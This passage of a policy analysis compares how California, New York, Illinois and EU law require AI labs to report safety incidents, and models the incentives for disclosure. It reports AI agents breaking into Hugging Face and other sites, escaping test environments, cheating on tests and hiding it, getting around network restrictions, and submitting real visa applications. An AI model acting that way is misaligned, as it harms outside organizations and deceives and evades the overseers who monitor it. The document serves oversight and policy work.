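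The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. They reasoned that better hacking ability increases the risk, but so do most improvements in AI, and that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less serious than a mass disaster. However, SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and escape from a developer's control, and the agents did both. The damage was small, but this category depends on the risk an incident demonstrates rather than the damage it does. The break-in therefore looks closer to reportable than the emergency office's brief remarks suggest, although a careful lawyer could still have advised OpenAI that it had no duty to report. The attorney general could sue over a missed report, and a court would then decide the question instead of the emergency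 office.

The answer matters more for incidents that no victim has noticed than for the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed publicly the day after it made the connection, in a post with more detail than the state's form requires. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but thinks there is more work to do. He told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits.

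Other US disclosure laws cover little of what these state laws leave out. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state also requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. If neither rule applies and nobody has been harmed, a lab may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behavior it discovers in testing.

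### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large frontier developers must register with the state by that date. The law gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers, a news site. A new state office will oversee the developers, and a research center at Binghamton University will help it review their safety frameworks.

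Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to California's but adds independent compliance audits starting in 2028. According to a press release from the California State Senate, it is the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. An auditor might find an incident that a lab had wrongly decided not to report, which a shorter deadline or higher penalty would not reveal.

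California moved in the same direction in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on AI audits. One sets up a framework for independent audits and the other creates a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. As CBS News describes them, the bills cover how auditors work, not which incidents labs must report.

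Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. So if hidden cheating in training doesn't have to be reported within 15 days in California, it doesn't have to be reported within 72 hours in New York either. Officials in New York and Illinois could interpret the same words more broadly, but California started a year earlier. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

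### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On August 21, 2026, a month after admitting its part in the break-in, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes to the law.

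It defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This definition would improve on the current law, because the word "could" covers near misses and nobody would have to prove deception or catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify. But a model that cheats on its tests, hides the cheating or interferes with OpenAI's own monitoring threatens no third party's data, so it would not count. An agent that reached an outside system during a training run would count only if it could have got past that system's security and exposed confidential information. The amendment would therefore apply to training but miss most of the misbehavior that labs see there.

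Critics focused on OpenAI's motives. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety", and it didn't support SB 53 until after he signed it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which sponsored the bill, found OpenAI's description of its past support "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because many policymakers hadn't yet grasped that a model can be dangerous before release. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails". The journalist Pranav Dixit suggested that OpenAI benefits from advertising how well its unreleased models can hack, and then from taking credit for slowing them down.

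In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the cost of monitoring could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller developers, though he accepted that the rules might also be necessary. SB 53 covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above its computing threshold, and few small companies can afford to do that, so the objection is weaker than it would be if the new duties applied to ordinary startups.

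OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have passed. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department doesn't have to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident, and SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to add to the list of incidents on its own. The yearly review is therefore narrower than Newsom's office suggested when it defended SB 53 as a law designed to change as threats do.

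## What must be reported under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act requires labs to report some incidents that California's SB 53 doesn't cover, because a serious incident under the Act doesn't have to involve a risk of mass disaster. However, the incident must cause actual harm, and the Act exempts most of what a lab does with a model before releasing it. Misbehavior that occurs only during training will therefore almost never qualify. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, is more likely to learn about it from the reports labs file on each model, or by asking the labs.

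### Two reporting duties

The Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and the most capable general-purpose models. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national authorities. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and is the one that matters for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

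Under Article 55, providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible fixes, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out. The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

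- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which has drawn wide criticism from industry.

A model that tampers with the tests that grade its code, or deceives its overseers during training, causes none of these harms. The EU definition is narrower than California's on this point. If a highly capable model secretly disabled its monitoring during training and engineers caught it the same day, SB 53 would arguably require a report, but Article 3(49) would not.

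A training incident is most likely to qualify under the item on fundamental rights, because that item doesn't require an injury. For example, if an agent in a training run got onto the internet and copied a database of Europeans' personal details, the lab might have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

### Models that are not yet on the market

Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider places it on the market. It does still cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reported that it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes a test environment, and that lawmakers and lawyers were debating whether to update the law.

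A lab could argue that a model's escape isn't real-world testing. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to check that it complies with the rules. OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

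However, recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for a report if a model's "development or use" causes a serious incident. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has also said the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

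Experts disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation, had to be reported. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that it probably didn't, because the Act exempts testing before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe.

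The exemption for testing before release probably doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, because customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. If only OpenAI's unreleased prototype had attacked, the company would have had a much better argument for not reporting it. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Even on that broader view, the exemption would cover an unreleased model that misbehaved only inside its training environment.

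### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days or specify what a report must contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in those details. The code is voluntary, and providers can use other means to show that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

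Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign still has to report serious incidents, but it hasn't promised to meet the code's deadlines.

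The deadlines for a first report, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code's text, depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape or theft of a model's weights | 5 days | No |
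| A death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Yes |

The reporting period starts when the lab becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the incident happens. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

An agent that breaks into another company would most naturally fall under the five-day rule. But Article 3(49) doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A lab that wanted to report less could therefore argue that a break-in counts only if it also caused a harm the Act lists. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting a serious incident, which leaves companies some leeway.

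The first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the lab's response, and anything the lab thinks officials should do. It also describes the available material on the model's role in the incident. The lab doesn't have to attach that material, but officials who read the description will know which logs to ask for. The lab then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

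A final report is due within 60 days of that. It must analyze the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. This is much more than the "short and plain statement" that California requires, and it can include the history of a model's training. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to training runs in May, so a proper root-cause analysis would have to discuss those runs.

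The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't need a report of its own. If a lab monitoring a released model finds near misses that seem connected to an actual incident, it includes them in its report on that incident.

Signatories recognize in the code that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and act legal notes that the Commission takes the same position in its reporting template. This may reassure a lab in its dealings with the AI Office, but it would do little to protect the lab in a lawsuit, where a plaintiff could still use the facts in the report.

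Under the code, signatories also agree to track relevant information in advance, because it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a lab notices an incident. They must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. A lawyer's advice to write less down would conflict with these promises to the regulator.

### What model reports tell the AI Office

Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report on each new model by the time they release it, or up to 15 business days later if they send an interim version first. The report must include the results of every evaluation that helps explain the model's systemic risks. These include loss of control, and the code lists deception as one of its possible causes. The report must also cover the limits of the lab's safety measures and developments that affect them, such as a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read.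 The lab can redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it, and the public gets a summary at most.

The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its attempts, the chance that five samples include at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)^5.

When p is 20%, that chance is about 67%. When p is 0.05%, the rate at which Claude Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in training, it falls to about 0.25%. The AI Office would need roughly 6,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attempt.

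The AI Office can ask for more samples, and labs must hand over any transcript that materially improves understanding of a risk. But the lab decides which transcripts those are, and the samples come from evaluations, so the AI Office doesn't get a random selection from the training logs.

A lab must update its Model Report if it learns something that seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples, including those involving "a similar model". A near miss while training an unreleased model could therefore require a lab to update the Model Report for a similar released model, even though it wouldn't require an incident report.

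### What the Commission can demand

The rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a lab to reduce a risk. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11, 2026, that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

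Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine providers for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The higher maximum in some news reports, €35 million or 7% of turnover, applies to banned uses of AI.

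The first requests went out in late August 2026 to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission didn't name the companies, and Arab48 points out that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the rules. In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their summer break-ins because the AI Office considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Several US attorneys general had already found OpenAI's public statements insufficient.

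The AI Office could try to obtain training logs under Article 91, which lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess whether a provider complies. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. A lab could object that the exemption for development before release protects the logs, and no court is known to have decided the point.

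The AI Office's capacity to analyze material is also uncertain. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that the office's staff were talented but far too few, and they supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Whether claimants could get a report

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they receive, including trade secrets, confidential, and Article 55 applies this rule to incident reports. Someone suing a lab could still ask the Commission for a report under the EU's law on public access to documents, but would probably fail. The Commission can refuse to release a document if releasing it would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors release. In *Commission v. EnBW* (2014), the EU's highest court let the Commission presume that releasing files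 from a cartel investigation would do such harm, even though the company requesting them wanted compensation from the cartel.

Article 78 binds officials rather than the lab, so a plaintiff could ask the lab for its own copy. US courts have disagreed about similar requests in price-fixing cases. In *In re Vitamins* (2002), a federal court in Washington, D.C., ordered companies to produce what they had submitted to the Commission. In *In re Rubber Chemicals* (2007), a federal court in Northern California refused, partly because the Commission objected. The original logs would be open to discovery either way.

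Besides the Product Liability Directive, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to claim compensation for harm done by AI, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law and a debate about who should be responsible for harm during testing.

Confidentiality helps a lab be frank with officials but limits what other labs can learn. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that the EU doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry or submit to an independent investigation.

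### What OpenAI reported

On July 23, Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told it about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public a day after discovering its role, so it must have told the Commission within about a day, well within the code's five-day limit.

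Anthropic's timing is harder to judge because the official didn't say when the company told the Commission. Anthropic announced its three break-ins, all from evaluations, about six days after finding them, when a five-day deadline would already have passed.

Both companies informed the Commission before its power to fine them took effect on August 2. But both were about to publish anyway, so they had little to lose by telling the Commission first. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle an incident they hoped to keep private.

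It is disputed whether OpenAI reported what its agents did to DseWiki, a German site for programmers. Between May 11 and July 2, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the site as a message board, according to researchers cited in EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reports that the agents exchanged methods for finishing evaluation tasks faster, but this doesn't establish whether they were in training or being evaluated.

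When Regnier discussed the site on September 7, he said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when. Bénin Web TV took this to be a report about the German site. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the German incident. As EFE and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quote him, Regnier didn't specify which incident the report covered, so he may have meant the July notification.

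Euractiv has firmer evidence about another case, because a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it. Independent researchers said that in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv doesn't make clear whether this happened in training or evaluation. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit.

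Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The Act's wording allows this. Unwanted edits to a wiki are a nuisance to its owners but hard to describe as serious harm to property. And if the researchers are right about RubyGems but the attack did no damage, it was a near miss, which the code doesn't require a lab to report separately.

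## Would wider reporting duties or legal protection change the incentives?

Neither California's law nor the EU's covers most of the misbehavior that labs see in training. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies largely decide how, when and what to report, even when a model breaks out of a test. Lawmakers could require labs to report more, or they could make reporting less risky. The rule for a single disclosure, D − B < q(D + S), gives a rough idea of how much either change would achieve.

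### A small fine and a confidential report

In the earlier example, disclosure cost the lab $100 million (D) and gained it $10 million (B). If the lab hid the facts and they came out, it paid D plus a further $150 million (S). Silence therefore had the lower expected cost when the chance of exposure, q, was below 0.36.

Suppose lawmakers add a fine for hiding an incident and set it at $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation. S rises from 150 to 151 and the threshold falls to 90/251, or about 0.359, so hardly any lab would change its decision.

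Suppose instead the lab can send a confidential report to a regulator. Writing it and answering the regulator's questions costs 40, and the lab gets no public credit, so B is zero. Hiding the facts still costs 250 if they come out. Silence is now cheaper only while q is below 40/250, or 0.16. Lawmakers would need a fine of about $312 million to lower the threshold that far for a public disclosure.

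| Reform | Net cost of disclosing | Cost if hidden facts come out | Silence is cheaper while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 250 | 0.36 |
| $1 million fine | 90 | 251 | 0.359 |
| $600 million fine | 90 | 850 | 0.11 |
| Confidential report | 40 | 250 | 0.16 |
| Confidential report with a 30% chance of becoming public | 58 | 250 | 0.23 |

A lab that puts its chance of exposure at 10% would stay silent in every row. If an audit raised that chance to 20%, the lab would file a confidential report but would publish only if it faced the enormous fine. Better detection and confidential reporting therefore work well together, and a small fine adds little to either.

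The $600 million fine is roughly what the EU could impose on a company with a turnover of €20 billion, so large fines can matter. But a fine of any size gives a lab no reason to disclose an event that it isn't legally required to report.

The last row shows what happens if confidentiality is unreliable. The report costs 40 if it stays secret and 100 if it gets out, for an expected cost of 58. SB 53 doesn't protect incident reports from discovery, so a lab in California has to allow for a similar risk.

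The calculation also doesn't account for the many companies that obey a clear rule even when the fine is trivial, because their lawyers and managers don't want to approve breaking the law. A duty to report could therefore achieve more than its fine suggests. However, the calculation also omits the effects on people outside the lab. Officials who receive a confidential report learn what went wrong, but researchers at other labs learn nothing unless the officials pass it on.

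### How a duty can help

A duty to report can remove the penalty for disclosing first. Anthropic alone got the headlines about blackmail for a month, although other companies' models behaved in much the same way. If every lab had to file the same kind of report by the same deadline, people could conclude little from the fact that one had filed.

A reporting duty would also make a lab's silence a violation that employees could report. If the law required a lab to report cheating in training and the lab didn't, California's general whistleblower law would protect an engineer who told the authorities. The lab would therefore have to assume a higher q.

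Auditors raise q further if they can see the right records. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of President Trump's AI task force, told CNBC in October that the government was not "just going to sit around" until companies vouched for their own work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by January 31, 2027. The agreement concerns "model safety" in general, and an auditor who doesn't read training logs won't expose much misbehavior in training.

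### How a duty can backfire

A reporting duty that begins when a lab discovers an incident gives the lab a reason not to look for incidents. Searching old records is already expensive, and a company that expected each discovery to lead to a report, an official inquiry and perhaps a lawsuit might search less. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring labs to monitor training and keep the records. GovAI's policy brief recommends specifying which data labs must preserve.

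Companies can also try to avoid reporting duties by relabeling what they do. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the state's testing permit, which would have required it to report crashes and the times when a human had to take over. Uber argued that its cars weren't legally autonomous because they needed a person at the wheel. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. An AI lab could similarly argue that an agent's break-in was an "infrastructure fault", but officials wouldn't see it happen, as they could with cars on public streets.

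The US chemical industry shows how much can go unreported under a vague duty. A 1976 law requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency promptly if they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered to cap penalties at $1 million for each company that searched its files and handed over studies it should already have submitted. More than 100 companies took part and submitted over 10,000 studies and reports. Some were probably precautionary, but the duty had existed for 15 years by then. The offer made the cost of admitting past failures to report predictable, and a safe harbor for AI labs would try to do the same.

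A company can also file a report on time and leave out the most important part.

### What an incomplete report cost Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting regulators. They played a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant regulators to see the dragging in the video, but a bad internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also left the dragging out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another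 agency.

Cruise's official fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted submitting a false report.

The other consequences were much worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless operations everywhere. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

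The incomplete report didn't cause all of this. The state also considered the cars unsafe, and General Motors blamed the cost of the business and growing competition. But Cruise hadn't caused the first collision, and if it had given a complete account on October 3, it might have had a serious safety problem without a reputation for hiding it. The law firm's report described an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and said managers had concentrated on correcting press stories that blamed Cruise for the whole accident.

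In the rule's terms, S was huge for Cruise because the state could take away its permit, and q was high because the car had recorded the crash and the victim was badly injured. An AI lab doesn't need a permit from California to train a model, and misbehavior confined to training has no victim. The Cruise case is therefore a good warning for a lab whose agents have broken into another company, but a much weaker one for a lab that has found cheating in its training logs.

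### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. FAA rules prohibit the agency from using the reports for enforcement, unless they concern an accident or a crime.

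A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days also gets some protection. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it will normally waive the penalty, as long as the violation was unintentional and the pilot has not been found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

The system has received more than two million reports, so people do use it, but we can't tell from that total what share of mistakes they report. NASA also warns against calculating accident risks from the numbers. Denmark offers a better comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, while promising confidentiality and no punishment in most cases. In a 2003 account of the change, Peter Majgård Nørbjerg put the number of reports at 15 in the year before the law and more than 900 in the year after. There was no control group,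 but chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Because Denmark changed the duty and the protection together, we can't tell which mattered more.

The FAA's program for airlines is a closer match for AI labs, because airlines are also companies protecting their business, while pilots and controllers are individuals protecting their careers. Airlines can usually avoid a fine if they disclose a violation before the agency learns of it, stop it immediately and agree to a lasting fix. Southwest Airlines used the program in March 2007 to disclose that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor then let it operate more than 1,400 further flights with those planes before it finished the inspections. After inspectors took the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

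A safe harbor for AI labs could go wrong in the same way. A lab might report that its agents were reaching the internet and then keep training, confident that the report protected it. Protection should therefore depend on stopping the problem as well as reporting it.

### How hospitals share their errors

Hospitals have a legal protection that would be more useful to a company worried about discovery. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, which compares it with reports from other hospitals. The analysis is privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't get it. The patient can still get the medical record and question the staff.

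Congress took a similar approach to cyberattacks in a 2022 law, CIRCIA, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| System | What it shields | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | The reporter's identity, and the report itself from use in FAA enforcement | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and anything the FAA finds out elsewhere |
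| Patient-safety privilege | Analysis prepared for a patient safety organization | Medical records, and other records the hospital keeps separately |
| CIRCIA | The report, and drafts written only to prepare it, from use in lawsuits | Logs, emails and all other records, even if they contain the same facts |

The evidence on the hospital privilege is mixed. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent later errors, but that figure is based on the hospitals' opinions rather than a count of errors.

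An earlier study by the same office suggests that legal fear is only part of the problem. It examined harm to Medicare patients in October 2008, before the rules for the new privilege took effect, and found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the cases. Staff often hadn't realized that they should report an event. AI engineers could easily make the same mistake when a model cheats in training, since many of them see this every week and consider it a bug.

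The privilege also doesn't always protect records that other laws require. In 2017 Florida's supreme court held that a hospital couldn't use it to withhold records of harmful incidents that state law required the hospital to keep. If an AI law required reports and also offered privilege, it would have to state clearly that the privilege covers the required reports, or courts might decide that it doesn't.

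### Safe harbors for AI labs, and for the people who inspect them

People use "safe harbor" for different proposals in AI policy. GovAI wants governments to pilot arrangements that reward developers with some protection for candid, early reports. It would also make reporting duties much wider, covering near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It recommends independent investigations of serious events and checks that labs have made the repairs they promised.

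*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier paper from the think tank IAPS, proposed shielding companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. It also suggested a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they participated in good faith. The bond would make silence more expensive because the regulator would already hold the money, but someone would still have to notice that the lab was hiding things.

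Brundage and colleagues mainly want to protect the researcher or auditor who examines the lab, rather than the lab itself. Their safe harbors would cover good-faith safety research and auditing, but auditors would qualify only if they followed established best practices. The safe harbors would also have to avoid leaving a gap in liability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends safe harbors for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers.

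Legally protecting a lab that reports lowers D in the rule, while protecting the people who inspect the lab raises q. If lawmakers could choose only one, protecting inspectors would be safer because it takes nothing away from victims. But it would do little to reveal what is in training logs unless the lab had to give inspectors access.

California's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let private organizations certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defense against some injury claims. This would have rewarded a lab for passing an inspection, but not for reporting that something had gone wrong. According to CBS News, the audit laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 deal with how auditors work rather than with protecting the companies they audit.

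### Who would pay for the protection

The main objection to legal protection is that victims need the evidence. Suppose an AI agent deletes a small shop's order records, and the shop closes. If the lab gets immunity because it reported the incident promptly, the owner bears the loss and the lab has less reason to prevent another incident.

A privilege covering only the lab's later report on which safeguards had failed and why would be fairer. The owner could still sue and demand the training log, the alerts that came before the accident and the engineers' messages about them, but she could not use the report. Her case would be slower and more expensive, because her lawyers would have to work out from those records what had failed. But without the privilege, the lab might never have written the report.

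That last point is the best argument for this compromise, because a narrow privilege would protect the kind of written review that lawyers now discourage after a data breach.

Legal protection for disclosures wouldn't do much to ease a lab's fear of its logs, which a plaintiff could still obtain and show to a jury. Removing that fear would require shielding the logs too. Few legislators would want to defend that, and they would be right not to, because a victim might then have no way to prove what the lab knew.

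Another problem with secrecy is that victims can't sue if they don't know what happened. Hospital patients usually know they have been in hospital, but most of the organizations that Claude broke into in 2026 had noticed nothing. If reports are confidential, the law also needs a separate rule requiring labs to notify anyone their models have harmed.

### Washington moves from threats to incentives

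The federal government began asking for reports in October 2026, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026), citing the New York Times, dates the applications to between May and August 2026. If that is correct, Anthropic took weeks or months to notice them. PJ Media's date of August 2025 would imply a year or more.

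Trump's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose such incidents and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The article notes that the report of the demand named no penalty or way of checking compliance. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. Anthropic had come forward voluntarily, so other labs may have concluded that volunteering information attracts demands.

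The task force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior defense official, will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, but Jay Clayton, who leads it, has said that it is considering mandatory reporting. Its recommendations are due in February 2027. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael has also threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against labs that don't cooperate. Losing foreign customers would cost a lab far more than SB 53's fine, but it is hard to plan around a threat that depends on one official's judgment.

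In November the task force changed its approach and asked federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious ones. According to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk, which relayed a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official, the task force worried that agencies' existing standards for taking action were out of date and discouraged companies from sharing information.

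Of the federal steps, this comes closest to a safe harbor, but it is narrow. Federal agencies can choose not to punish a company, but they can't stop California's attorney general or private plaintiffs from suing, and those are the parties that have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. An incident confined to training also might not count as a cybersecurity incident.

Politics could also cut short any protection for labs that report in confidence. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who promise to investigate AI companies. A lab's confidential report to an agency could end up before one of those committees, which gives the lab a reason not to report. But the investigations would also make hidden facts more likely to come out, which gives it a reason to disclose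 them first.

### Guidance that covers training

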